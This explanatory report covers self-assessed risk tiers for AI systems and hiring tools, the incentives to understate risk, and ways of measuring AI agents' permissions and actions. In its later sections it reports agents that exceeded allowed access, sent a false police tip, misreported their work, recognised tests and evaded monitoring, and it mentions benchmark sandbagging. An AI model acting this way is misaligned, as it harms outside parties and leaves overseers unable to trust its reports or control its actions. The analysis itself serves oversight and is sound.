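A separate set of questions scores the department's safeguards, such as consultation and checks on data quality. If the department earns at least 80% of the available points, the tool takes 15% off the raw impact score. A system with a raw score of 54% would fall from Level III to Level II, and the department could then let it make final decisions without a person. A department can therefore understate a system's impact by playing down its effects or by exaggerating the safeguards, and a few generous answers about consultation could be enough to lower the system's level.

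The directive also requires departments to publish their completed assessments, so a lawyer whose client lost a permit can compare the published answers with what happened in the case. But a department that wrongly decides the directive doesn't apply will have no assessment to publish.

US federal agencies make a similar judgement without a score. An April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office, M-25-21, tells each agency to identify its "high-impact" uses of AI and apply minimum safeguards to them. A use is high-impact when the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. The classification depends partly on how much weight officials give the output, which a description of the software wouldn't reveal.

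New York City also depends on its agencies to report which AI tools they use, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). The city's technology office said its annual report in March documented a record number of algorithmic tools. The number could have risen because agencies used more tools or reported them more fully.

### New York City's hiring law

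Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, applies to private employers in New York City that use automated tools to choose whom to hire or promote. Each year, they must have an independent auditor test the tool for racial and gender bias and must publish the results. They must also tell candidates that they use the tool. Employers that break the law can be fined between $500 and $1,500 a day.

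The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. Under the city's rules, a tool does so if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other single factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Suppose two shops use the same software to score CVs. One gives the score 40% of the weight in its decision and no other factor more than 30%. The other gives the score 30% and the interview 40%. Only the first shop needs an audit, and an applicant cannot tell which shop that is.

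The employer decides which description fits its system, so the independent auditor becomes involved only after the employer has made a classification that no outsider has checked.

### What 155 students found

*Null Compliance* (2024) tested how much of the required information a job seeker could find. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched for bias audits and notices from 391 employers. The researchers had drawn these employers at random from a list of 511, made up largely of companies that had hired Cornell graduates or offered many internships. Each student spent up to 30 minutes on an employer's website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages, and the researchers then verified what the students had found.

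| Employers | Number checked | Bias audits found | Notices found |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had published both documents. When Consumer Reports wrote to employers on the researchers' behalf, 26 replied, and two of them supplied audits that the students hadn't found. The students also couldn't see notices that employers sent only to applicants, because they never applied for jobs. The sample leans towards professional jobs, so the result may not hold for warehouses or restaurants.

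Even a perfect search wouldn't have given a compliance rate, because nobody knows how many of the employers the law covered. The rate among the 267 employers in the group could be anywhere from about 5%, if the law covered all of them, to 100%, if it covered only the 14 with New York jobs and published audits. Surveys suggest that AI is widespread in recruitment, which makes 100% hard to believe, but they don't measure how much weight employers give a tool's output, so they can't establish how many the law covered.

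The researchers call this situation "null compliance" and list seven possible explanations for an employer's silence. Some are innocent, such as when the employer has no such tool or sends its notices by email. Others suggest a breach, such as when the employer doesn't know about the law or has had an audit done but kept it private. The most difficult case is an employer that uses a tool but has decided that the law doesn't cover it. Its silence is lawful only if that decision was correct, and an outsider would need to know how the employer makes its hiring decisions to check.

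This last explanation seems to be common. Of the 26 employers that replied, 23 said that the law didn't apply to them. They may all have been right, and employers that replied may differ from those that didn't. One employer had published an audit but argued in a long disclaimer that its tool fell outside the law, so a published audit doesn't prove that an employer was covered. Another said it used such tools elsewhere but, to comply with the law, not for New York jobs. A count of published audits would miss this effect of the law.

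The published audits were also very favourable. They report impact ratios, which compare how often a tool selects one group with how often it selects the most favoured group. A ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign of discrimination in US employment practice, and only nine of the 386 ratios in the study were that low. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below 0.8. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. *Null Compliance* can't prove that employers withheld bad results, but one employer had removed an audit with two ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search.

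### The state's audit of the city

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, was poorly placed to do better than the students. According to *Null Compliance*, enforcement depended on complaints, and the department had no power to investigate on its own initiative. Job applicants were unlikely to complain about a tool they didn't know an employer was using.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the department's enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the audit, which covered July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% of them never reached the department. An applicant who tried to report a suspected breach might therefore not have reached the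 department either.

The department had reviewed 32 published bias audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems. These weren't proven breaches, but the size of the gap suggests that the department's reviews were missing a lot. The department hadn't used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

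Both sets of reviewers examined audits that employers had chosen to publish. More careful reading would catch more errors in those audits, but it wouldn't find an employer that had wrongly decided the law didn't apply to it and published nothing. Among other changes, the department agreed to interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. This could help identify such employers by showing how much influence a score has on a hiring decision.

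The department has since become a more aggressive regulator in general, with more money and staff, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). It would still need a way to choose which silent employers to check for wrongly claimed exclusions. If employers had to file a short signed explanation when they decided that the law didn't apply to them, inspectors would have a list to sample from and a specific statement to compare with what they find.

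## Why a deployer may gain by understating

An employer that decides New York City's hiring law doesn't cover its software saves the cost of an audit. A deployer that understates its AI agent's risks can save far more. Whether the deployer comes out ahead depends on how likely it is to be caught and how much it would lose if it were.

### The saving and the expected penalty

Let G be the amount a deployer saves each year by being in a lower tier, p the probability that somebody detects the understatement that year, and F everything the deployer would then lose, from fines to cancelled contracts. The expected penalty is p multiplied by F. A deployer that cares only about money gains by understating when

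G > pF

Suppose the controls on the refund agent would cost the retailer $200,000 a year in the high tier and $20,000 in the low tier, so G is $180,000. To deter the retailer, F must exceed $9 million if p is 2%, but only $900,000 if p is 20%.

An order to adopt the high-tier controls from now on adds nothing to F, because an honest retailer would be paying for them anyway. Repaying a year's savings as well would add only $3,600 to the expected penalty at a p of 2%. A fine of $1,500 a day, the maximum under New York City's hiring law, comes to $547,500 over a year, which would deter this retailer only if p were above 33%. A firm's worth also limits F. A shop worth $2 million can't lose $9 million, so at a p of 2% no fine would deter it.

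The retailer may also be able to reach the lower tier honestly, such as by capping refunds at $20. If the extra work for clerks cost $50,000 a year, the cap would still save $130,000, and lying would gain the retailer only $50,000 more. At a p of 2%, an F of $2.5 million would then be enough to deter the lie. Rules that reward real reductions in risk therefore make understatement easier to deter.

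*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026), a theoretical paper on people and firms that adapt to scoring systems, finds that those being scored respond only to the product of detection (p) and penalty (F), so doubling either has the same effect on them. The two have different effects on everyone else because audits sometimes accuse honest people. In the paper's model, an organisation that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations prefers severe penalties and little detection, while a planner who counts that harm prefers milder penalties and more detection.

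### What the inequality leaves out

High-tier controls take time as well as money. If outside validation delays the launch by three months, and the agent would save $30,000 a month in wages, understating is worth another $90,000 in the first year. Competition can increase the gain, because an honest retailer may lose customers to a rival that understates, launches sooner and has lower costs.

*From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) argues that when duties rise with assessed risk, firms have an incentive to reduce their "formal exposure" instead of their real impact, for example by passing risk to downstream users. It describes such responses as rational in competitive markets. They don't always require a false statement. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) points out that a vendor can use the AI Act's rule on changes of purpose to pass a provider's duties to its customers.

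The inequality also treats the retailer as a single decision-maker, but a product manager whose bonus depends on launching before Christmas may fill in the form. If an inspector finds the understatement three years later, the company pays, and the manager may have left. Conversely, an executive who personally signs the form might lose their career over a saving that mostly benefits shareholders.

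Vague questions reduce the expected penalty because a deployer can defend a slanted answer even after an inspector questions it. Suppose inspectors examine 20% of deployers each year but can prove only one in ten slanted answers false. The retailer's effective p is then 2%, and the F needed to deter it rises from $900,000 to $9 million. A regulator that writes a vague form could therefore lose most of the benefit of frequent inspections.

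Other considerations favour honesty. Controls prevent some losses that the retailer would bear. If monitoring would stop $60,000 of mistaken refunds a year, skipping it saves a net $120,000, and the F needed at a p of 2% falls to $6 million. The retailer has less reason to consider harm to others, such as a customer whose address the agent reveals. Business customers can raise both p and F, since a fashion brand that finds a false description may cancel its contract without waiting for a regulator.

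Professional norms can also discourage understating. A security engineer may refuse to sign a false form regardless of the expected penalty. But norms probably work best against outright lies, and less well when a colleague can point to a defensible reading of the question that would save $180,000.

### Why scores gather just below a cut-off

Under *Recursive Governance*, an agent that scores 15.3 is in the middle tier and one that scores 15.1 is in the lowest. Their risks are almost the same, but their controls may differ greatly in cost. Lowering a score from 25 to 16 doesn't change the agent's tier. A deployer therefore has the most to gain from a small understatement when its agent is just above a cut-off.

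Larger understatements are presumably easier to notice. Suppose the chance of being caught, p, rises by 2 percentage points for every point a deployer takes off its score, and the penalty, F, is $3 million. Each point then adds $60,000 to the expected penalty, so a deployer would take off up to three points to save $180,000. Deployers of agents with true scores between 15.2 and 18.2, such as the refund agent at 16.4, would report just under 15.2, and deployers of agents with higher scores would report honestly. Reported scores would cluster just below 15.2, with a gap just above it.

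An auditor might look first at the deployers clustered just below the threshold. The cluster doesn't prove that anyone lied, because deployers that make real changes to qualify for the lower tier also end up there.

Smaller steps between tiers wouldn't necessarily reduce the number of false reports. If three cut-offs worth $60,000 each replaced one worth $180,000, deployers would understate a score by at most one point, but they would do so near three cut-offs instead of one. If true scores were evenly spread, about as many agents would be misreported, each by less.

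In this example, the misclassified agents are the least risky of those that belong above the line, which limits the damage. ARC offers less protection. If an agent's only score of 3 is for full authority to execute transactions, its deployer can lower its tier by changing that one answer, however dangerous the authority is.

Measured thresholds create the same incentive. *Red Teaming AI Policy* describes how developers might deliberately make a model underperform on benchmarks ("sandbagging") so that the EU doesn't classify it as posing systemic risk.

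### When the regulator can't check an answer

In economics, cheap talk is a statement that carries no direct penalty for the speaker and that the listener can't verify. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analysed what a listener can learn from cheap talk when the speaker knows more but wants a somewhat different decision. It found that the speaker reveals only a range in which the truth lies, and that the listener does better when the two sides' interests are closer.

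A simplified version from an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture shows why. Adapted to AI agents, it gives each agent a risk t between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The regulator wants the strictness of the controls to equal t, while the deployer wants t − b, where b measures how far their interests differ. If b is 0.1 and the regulator believes every report, a deployer whose agent has a risk of 0.7 will report 0.6 and get the controls it wants. The regulator can foresee this, so it can't take exact reports at face value.

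The deployer can still credibly say whether its agent is "low" or "high" risk. With b at 0.1, the dividing line is at 0.7. The regulator responds to "low" with controls of 0.35 and to "high" with controls of 0.85, the average risk in each range. A deployer whose risk is 0.7 would like controls of 0.6, which is equally far from both, so it has no preference. Deployers below the line prefer the lighter controls and those above it prefer the stricter ones, so all of them tell the truth without any threat of a penalty.

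As the deployer's interests diverge from the regulator's (as b grows), fewer deployers say "high". The dividing line between "low" and "high" is at 0.5 + 2b, so it reaches 1 when b reaches 0.25. Every deployer then says "low", so the regulator learns nothing from the reports.

In this model, a deployer with a riskier agent wants stricter controls. That assumption is plausible for risks to the deployer itself, since the retailer would want close supervision of an agent that could empty its bank account. It is much less plausible for harm to outsiders, where the retailer may resemble the job applicant in the MIT lecture, who will claim to be a good employee whether or not it is true. A regulator can therefore expect unverified answers to be more informative about dangers to the deployer than about dangers to its customers.

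*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) models speakers who lose something by lying, and lose more by telling bigger lies, perhaps because of random audits or because they dislike lying. Almost everyone in the model still exaggerates, and speakers with the most favourable information cluster at the most favourable statements. The listener expects this and discounts what it hears, so a speaker who told the truth would seem worse than they were. Statements move closer to the truth as speakers stand to lose more by lying.

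A fixed rubric such as ARC's does not discount an answer, even if everyone knows that deployers slant it. Honest deployers therefore avoid unfair suspicion, but those that exaggerate get the full benefit.

### When silence is a bad sign

A regulator can learn much more if deployers may withhold facts but can't lie about them. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, illustrates this with a seller of boxes that can hold up to 100 apples. The buyer can count the apples after the sale, so the seller can't safely lie. If the seller labels a box "at least six apples", the buyer should assume it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. The buyer should also assume that an unlabelled box is empty. A seller with any apples therefore does best by stating the true number.

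The maximum refund an agent can issue without approval could work in the same way, if software enforces the limit and an inspector can read the setting. A retailer with a $20 cap would gladly disclose it. One with a $50 cap would then disclose too, so that no one suspects its cap is higher. Retailers with higher caps would follow for the same reason, until only those with no cap stayed silent.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached a similar result for what he called persuasion games, such as a regulated firm trying to influence a regulator. If communication is free and the regulator can detect that the firm is withholding something, the regulator should assume the missing information is very unfavourable, so the firm's best response is to disclose everything.

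The regulator must also know that the firm has the information. New York's hiring law did not meet this condition, because an employer could have an innocent reason for staying silent. A compulsory question comes closer, because the regulator can see when a deployer leaves it blank, but the deployer may not know the answer.

People may also fail to infer that withheld information is probably unfavourable. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a laboratory game. Participants with private information tended to disclose it when it was favourable and withhold it when it wasn't. Many recipients weren't suspicious enough of missing information unless they got repeated feedback. If a rule gave every blank the worst score, officials would not need to make this inference. MCP's cautious defaults for missing tool hints are a small example of such a rule.

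Deployers can also report selectively without leaving any answer blank. *Position* (2026), a paper proposing standard, machine-readable risk documents for AI, warns that developers may omit unfavourable results or choose unrepresentative tests. If the retailer tests its agent ten times and reports only the best result, the number is accurate, but the regulator may never learn of the other nine. Specifying the test in advance and asking for the results of every run would make the omission easier to detect.

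Some important facts are too expensive to verify, such as how carefully clerks review refunds. Grossman suggests that a seller can instead guarantee an outcome that is easy to observe, as a car maker does with a warranty against breakdowns. An agent's vendor could promise to reimburse the retailer for every refund sent to the wrong person. If the vendor claimed excellent accuracy but refused to offer this guarantee, the retailer would have reason to doubt the claim.

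### Who sought an online trust seal

A study of website seals offers some evidence on who seeks a certificate that is easy to get. TRUSTe, a private company, certified the privacy practices of websites and let those sites display its seal. It relied mainly on applicants' own assessments, and its income came from the sites it certified. It had revoked only two certificates in ten years. BBBOnLine, a competitor, evaluated applicants in more detail and required them to belong to a local Better Business Bureau with a satisfactory record of handling complaints.

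Edelman compared certified and uncertified sites among roughly half a million of the most popular websites in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (2009). He used ratings from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software entered a different email address in each web form to see how much junk mail followed, and installed downloads on virtual computers to check for spyware.

| Sites | Number | Rated untrustworthy | Share |
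|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe's seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe's seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine's privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |

Sites with TRUSTe's seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. The difference remained statistically significant after Edelman controlled for the sites' popularity and type. It was smaller but still significant among sites that offered downloads or web forms, which had more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests.

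The evidence that BBBOnLine's stricter checks worked is weak. Only three of its sites were untrustworthy, the difference from other sites wasn't statistically significant, and among sites with forms or downloads, its sites were estimated to be less trustworthy than others. Its checks were also slow, and it eventually stopped accepting applicants to the privacy programme.

Edelman also looked at TRUSTe's old membership lists. None of its 28 members in January 1998 were untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of 1,554 members in January 2006. He judged every site by its recent conduct, so the increase shows that worse sites joined later, not that early members got worse. He suggests that the first members gave the seal a good reputation, which later members could profit from until users noticed the change.

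TRUSTe (2006) rejected the findings of an early version of the study, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every successful applicant had to make changes first. Both statements could be true without contradicting Edelman, since a site can improve and still be worse than average. Edelman, who disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, acknowledged that its tests didn't match TRUSTe's rules. A site could send hundreds of emails a week and still qualify for the seal. The study therefore shows that the seal attracted a disproportionate number of sites that users had reason to avoid, but not that the 50 sites lied to TRUSTe.

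Websites chose whether to apply for a seal, whereas a compulsory risk form covers good and bad deployers alike. Seals are more like optional benefits that depend on self-assessment, such as the exemption from the AI Act's high-risk class. The providers most eager to claim that exemption may not be those with the safest systems.

### How many strategic deployers are enough

Most organisations may comply without comparing G with pF. Kartik cites experiments in which people were reluctant to lie even when they would lose nothing by lying, and others in which they revealed more than cheap-talk models predict. SiteAdvisor rated almost 95% of TRUSTe-certified sites as trustworthy. Companies may behave differently from laboratory subjects, but it would be surprising if every deployer that could understate did so.

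Even a minority of deployers who understate can make the answers unsafe to rely on. Suppose 20% of agents belong in the high tier, some of their deployers understate, and all deployers of low-risk agents describe them correctly. The share of agents in the low tier that belong in the high tier is then as follows.

| High-risk deployers that understate | Low-tier agents that are really high-risk |
|---|---|
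| 0% | 0% |
| 8% | 2% |
| 21% | 5% |
| 50% | 11% |
| 100% | 20% |

The share of strategic deployers a regulator can tolerate depends on how much harm their agents could do. If it can tolerate one high-risk agent in every 50 in the low tier, it reaches that limit when 8% of high-risk deployers understate, or 1.6% of all deployers. If it can tolerate one in 20, the limit is about 21% of high-risk deployers. The answers become completely uninformative only when every high-risk deployer understates. Even when half of them do, an agent in the low tier is much less likely to be high-risk than one picked at random, so the form still helps the regulator decide where to look.

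Untrustworthy holders can more easily ruin the value of a voluntary certificate. Edelman shows that a seal is evidence of trustworthiness only if trustworthy sites are more likely to hold it than untrustworthy ones. Only 0.17% of trustworthy sites had TRUSTe's seal, so 23 of the 13,198 untrustworthy sites holding it would have been enough to make it a bad sign, and 50 held it.

Strategic deployers may also be concentrated among those running the most dangerous agents, because these agents tend to need the most expensive controls and so offer the largest G. Honest mistakes add to the numbers in the table too. If the retailer doesn't know that its agent can send refunds without approval, a larger fine won't make its description accurate unless the fine prompts it to check.

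## What deployers do not know, and what can be measured instead

The retailer's staff may describe the refund agent in good faith and still miss a permission, an update to the model or a saved note that changes how the agent handles complaints. Software often contains evidence of these, so a regulator can measure some of what deployers are asked to report on a form.

### Developers who struggled to assess their own agents

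Lee, He and colleagues interviewed 35 developers from different product teams at IBM for *The Perils of Agency* (2026). All of the developers had worked on the risks of an agent with human users. In interviews of about an hour, each developer ranked five risks of their own product and mapped one risk's causes, consequences and safeguards.

Ten developers struggled to assess risk. Some had too few realistic cases to test on, and others doubted that general benchmarks reflected how their agents would behave in use. One developer, whose agent handled legal and compliance questions, said there was "almost no way to say that this is correct, this is incorrect".

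Fifteen developers described limited ownership of risks that came from other teams' components or that they saw as somebody else's job. One team's agent relied on a tool with a security flaw that the tool's owners didn't prioritize fixing. If a regulator sent these developers a form, each might answer accurately about their own part, but perhaps nobody could answer for the whole agent.

These figures count the people who raised a subject in conversation, so they don't measure how common each problem is. All 35 also worked for one large company with an AI ethics board, and Lee and colleagues recruited people who already had experience handling agents' risks. Staff at a clothing retailer would probably find this work harder.

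### How an accurate description goes wrong

An agent may have permissions that nobody meant to give it. Suppose the retailer connects its refund agent to the payment system with a key that its accounting software already uses. If the key also allows changes to suppliers' bank details, the agent will be able to make those changes, although the project team only wanted it to issue refunds. An agent that works through an employee's logged-in browser can do whatever that employee can do, and the payment system will record the agent's actions under the employee's name.

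Even a leading AI developer can be wrong about an agent's access. In cybersecurity tests, Anthropic told its Claude models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding with the partner that built the tests, the models did have access, and they treated real systems as part of the exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems this way. Trying to open an outside website from the test environment would probably have revealed the mistake in seconds.

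The model inside an agent can change while the retailer's code and settings stay the same. Many providers offer a model name that always refers to the latest version, so a form completed in March may describe an agent that runs on a different model by June. The retailer can stay on a specific version and repeat its tests before switching, but it will have to switch when the provider withdraws the old model.

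An agent's memory can change its behaviour without any update. If a clerk tells the refund agent to skip the photograph check for one loyal customer, and the agent saves this as a general rule, later customers may get refunds without a photograph. Agents can also lose instructions. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) explains that an agent on a long task may drop a rule such as "confirm before acting" when it summarises its earlier context to make room. The rule remains in the retailer's files, so an employee who reads them will describe a safeguard that the agent no longer applies.

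Connections to other agents are even harder to describe. The refund agent might send a claim for a damaged parcel to a courier company's agent, which could store the customer's address or pass it on. The retailer can list the connection on its form, but it can't see what happens after the data leaves its own agent. Li and colleagues add that errors can spread from one agent to the next, and that tests of single agents can't predict such failures.

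Finally, a form covers only the agents its author knows about. If a marketing employee connects a personal AI agent to the retailer's shared mailbox without asking, the retailer has a second agent that can read and answer complaints. The head of IT could then describe the refund agent perfectly and still wrongly state that it is the company's only agent.

### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

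Sometimes a deployer knows an agent's tools and instructions but doesn't foresee what the agent will do with them. In July 2026, Anthropic ran an automated test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page, about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, had a police tip form. The model wrote that it might have information and that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page didn't describe a suspect. It left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form.

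Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's account of the model's instructions, which barred it from logging in, opening accounts, buying things, giving out personal data and sending anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions". An employee who read them could therefore have honestly reported that the agent browsed public pages and did nothing destructive. It would have been more useful to ask whether the agent could send information to anyone outside the company. It could, whatever its instructions said, because it was able to submit web forms.

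According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to investigators, so it did little damage. But Anthropic didn't discover the tip until 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and the police didn't know about it until Anthropic told them in October. Anthropic believes the model was only producing example content and wasn't trying to mislead anyone. If so, even an agent that isn't trying to deceive anyone can do something its deployer would never have thought to declare.

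Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists four kinds of unintended action, including submitting a sensitive form and working around restrictions to reach data that required an access token or a fee. Anthropic considers the cases minor, and a list of discovered cases doesn't show how often such actions happen.

Testing can reveal unforeseen behaviour if the tester repeats the test often enough. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access deliberately switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. At that rate, a tester who stopped after five runs would have about a 30% chance of never seeing this behaviour.

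### What vendors disclose and what an inventory records

A retailer that buys an agent relies partly on what the vendor publishes about it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 prominent agents using public information and correspondence with their developers. It found no published results of internal safety tests for 25 of them and no information about third-party testing for 23. The vendors may have run tests and kept the results private, but their customers would still have to test the agents themselves or rely on sales material.

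A standard inventory could make omissions easier to spot. Software companies already use a "bill of materials" to list the components in a product, but it doesn't show whether an agent can send an email without approval. *AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) proposes an additional record of what an agent may do. The record covers the agent's tools, credentials, memory, approval rules and logs, among other things, and whoever fills it in can mark a field "unknown".

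Dutta and Moharir completed the record for 13 open-source agents. Seven combined high autonomy with access to high-risk tools, which they treat as a reason to review an agent first, not as proof that it is unsafe. They then scored the agents with two formulas, which produced similar rankings (a correlation of 0.73, where 1 means an identical order). The cut-offs between risk bands still needed human calibration, so agreement on the facts about an agent may not settle its tier. The study didn't test whether two people would complete the record the same way.

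Dutta and Moharir also made 33 changes to the records, such as adding a tool, removing an approval step or switching off logging. Their software identified the type of change every time. But they changed only the records, not running agents, so the software would miss a tool that an engineer had connected without updating the record. It could catch that tool if it filled in the record from the agent's live settings each time.

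### Working out the tier from permissions and actions

A power plant's emission monitor measures what leaves the chimney, so the regulator doesn't have to rely on the operator's own account. Several records could provide a similar check on the refund agent.

| Record | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions granted to the agent's accounts | The most it can do through those accounts | Accounts nobody has linked to the agent |
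| Gateway log | Which tools it called, when and with what inputs | Calls that avoided the gateway |
| Payment system's ledger | Which refunds went out | Whether the customers were entitled to them |
| Approval log | Which refunds a clerk approved first | How carefully the clerk looked |

The permissions are available before launch. If the payment system lets the agent's account issue refunds, software can assign the top score for authority to execute transactions, regardless of whether the retailer describes the agent as only "creating refund requests". This method is cautious, because it counts permissions the agent may never use. A retailer that wants a lower score can remove the permission, which also makes the agent safer.

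After launch, the retailer can send the agent's tool calls through a gateway, a program that sits between an agent and its tools and can record or block each call. Suppose the ledger shows 6,000 automated refunds in a month and the gateway log shows 5,700. The other 300 bypassed the gateway, perhaps through an old key or an undeclared agent. If the approval log contains a clerk's prior approval for only 400 of the 5,700, then the agent issued the other 5,300 without one, and the retailer's description of its approval process no longer matters much.

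Logs are weaker evidence about rare events. If a reviewer checks 1,000 randomly chosen refunds and finds no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 0.3% at the 95% confidence level, or 300 in 100,000 refunds. This upper bound applies only while the agent and its work stay roughly the same, so a new model or a Christmas rush could make the sample outdated.

A log should record what happened, not what the agent reports. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe misrepresentation of success in about 2% of them. In one session, an agent said it had converted a set of tests after deleting one it couldn't convert. Some agents falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work. If the refund agent can write "approved by clerk" in the approval log by itself, the log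 is very weak evidence that a clerk approved the refund.

Someone also has to search the right logs. Anthropic first looked for its cybersecurity incidents in about 141,000 transcripts and found three. That search missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access, where Anthropic found a fourth incident in August, seven months after it happened. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found all four known incidents again and nothing else as serious, which is some evidence that the method works. Few deployers could afford a search on that scale, although a retailer with one agent would have far less to search.

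No log reliably records an agent's purpose. An agent that reads documents, scores them and sorts the results may be ranking sales leads or job applicants, and it could make the same tool calls in the same order for both. Under the EU's AI Act, only the second use is likely to be high-risk. The contents of the documents would often reveal the difference, but reading them could expose private information. Logs may also fail to show who is affected. A $60 refund sent to the wrong account looks the same in the log whether the customer barely notices or can't pay for food that week. A regulator therefore still needs the deployer to state what the agent is for and whom it affects.

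### Signed and hardware-backed records

A retailer that controls its own logs could edit them before an inspection. One defence is to calculate a fingerprint of each entry, a short code that changes if anyone alters the entry, and to include it in the next entry. If someone altered Monday's refunds, they would no longer match the fingerprint stored in the following entry. The retailer could still recalculate all the later fingerprints, so it should regularly send the latest one to an outsider, such as its insurer. If it then altered an older entry, the recalculated fingerprints would no longer match the one the insurer held.

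A digital signature adds evidence of who produced the log, as long as nobody else has the signing key. Neither the signature nor the chain shows that the logged content was true, and a signed agent card has the same limit. The chain also omits refunds that never passed through the gateway.

Hardware can provide evidence about the gateway. Some computers have a secure chip or a protected area of the processor that calculates a fingerprint of the software as it loads and signs it with a key that the owner can't extract. Engineers call this "remote attestation", although it is a measurement and not a statement by an organisation. An inspector who knows the fingerprint of an approved gateway can check that the retailer's machine loaded that version and not one that leaves out entries that would embarrass the retailer.

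This works less well for the agent as a whole. The language model usually runs on the provider's computers, so the retailer's hardware can't identify it, and the provider would have to supply its own signed measurement. If both measurements matched the approved software, that would be good evidence that neither program had been substituted. It would still be a poor predictor of behavior, because a new customer message or a changed memory could make the same software act differently tomorrow.

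### Agents that recognise a test

A regulator could run the agent through a standard test and assign a tier from the results, but it would have to choose the test carefully. Li and colleagues ran twelve models through four safety benchmarks and compared the four rankings. Agreement between the rankings was 0.10, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). The benchmarks cover three different kinds of risk, so some disagreement is reasonable, and four rankings are a small sample. But a vendor allowed to choose its own benchmark could probably find one that made its agent look good.

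Models can also detect that they are being tested. Before Claude Haiku 4.5 sent its false tip, Anthropic had tried it on three extreme scenarios, one involving an attempted murder. The model's responses often included statements that the scenario looked like a test, so Anthropic did not trust the full results to represent real behaviour and withheld them, according to a passage quoted by Willison.

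The problem may be growing. Anthropic audited Claude Mythos 5.2 with tools that examine a model's internal activity. In 43% of the transcripts, awareness of a test appeared to influence a concrete choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. These figures come from the system card, the safety report published with the model, as discussed in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). The post criticizes the card for giving little indication of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse.

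Models do not always behave better when they recognise a test. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) of OpenAI compared how six models responded to warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in similar real work. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did. Correct and incorrect explanations moved the results in opposite directions. A test could therefore place an agent in a tier that is too high or too low.

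Records of ordinary work avoid much of this difficulty, because a reviewer can choose which jobs to examine after the agent has finished them. Some difficulty remains, because agents can act on the possibility that someone is watching even outside a formal test. Zhang also found severe attempts to evade monitoring in about 2% of the real coding sessions.

### Privacy labels on phone apps

With phone apps, what developers declare can be compared on a large scale with what their software does. Since December 2020, Apple has required developers to complete a privacy label for each app in its App Store, listing what data the app collects and why. Outsiders can check part of a label by running the app and recording what it sends.

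*Goodbye Tracking?* (Kollnig et al., 2022) compared the privacy labels of 1,759 apps from the UK App Store with what the apps did. About a fifth of the apps declared that they collected no data. Roughly 80% of those contained at least one tracking library, which is ready-made code for following users. More than two-thirds contacted a known tracking company when first opened, compared with about nine in ten of the apps that declared some data collection. The "no data" label was therefore a little informative, but a user who relied on it would usually have been misled.

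The two measurements differ as an agent's permissions differ from its actions. An app may contain a tracking library and never use it, and a short test may miss data the app sends only after a purchase. Contact with a tracking company also doesn't prove that a label is false, because Apple doesn't count data as collected if the recipient keeps it only long enough to answer a request. An observer on the network can't see how long the recipient keeps it.

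*Lalaine* (Xiao et al., 2023) examined 5,102 apps and also tried to infer why each app sent the data. It found that labels often left out a type of data, gave the wrong purpose or listed only some of the purposes. It would be harder to infer why an AI agent sent data, because an agent may use the same email tool to confirm a refund and to reject a job applicant, whereas advertising code in an app generally has one job.

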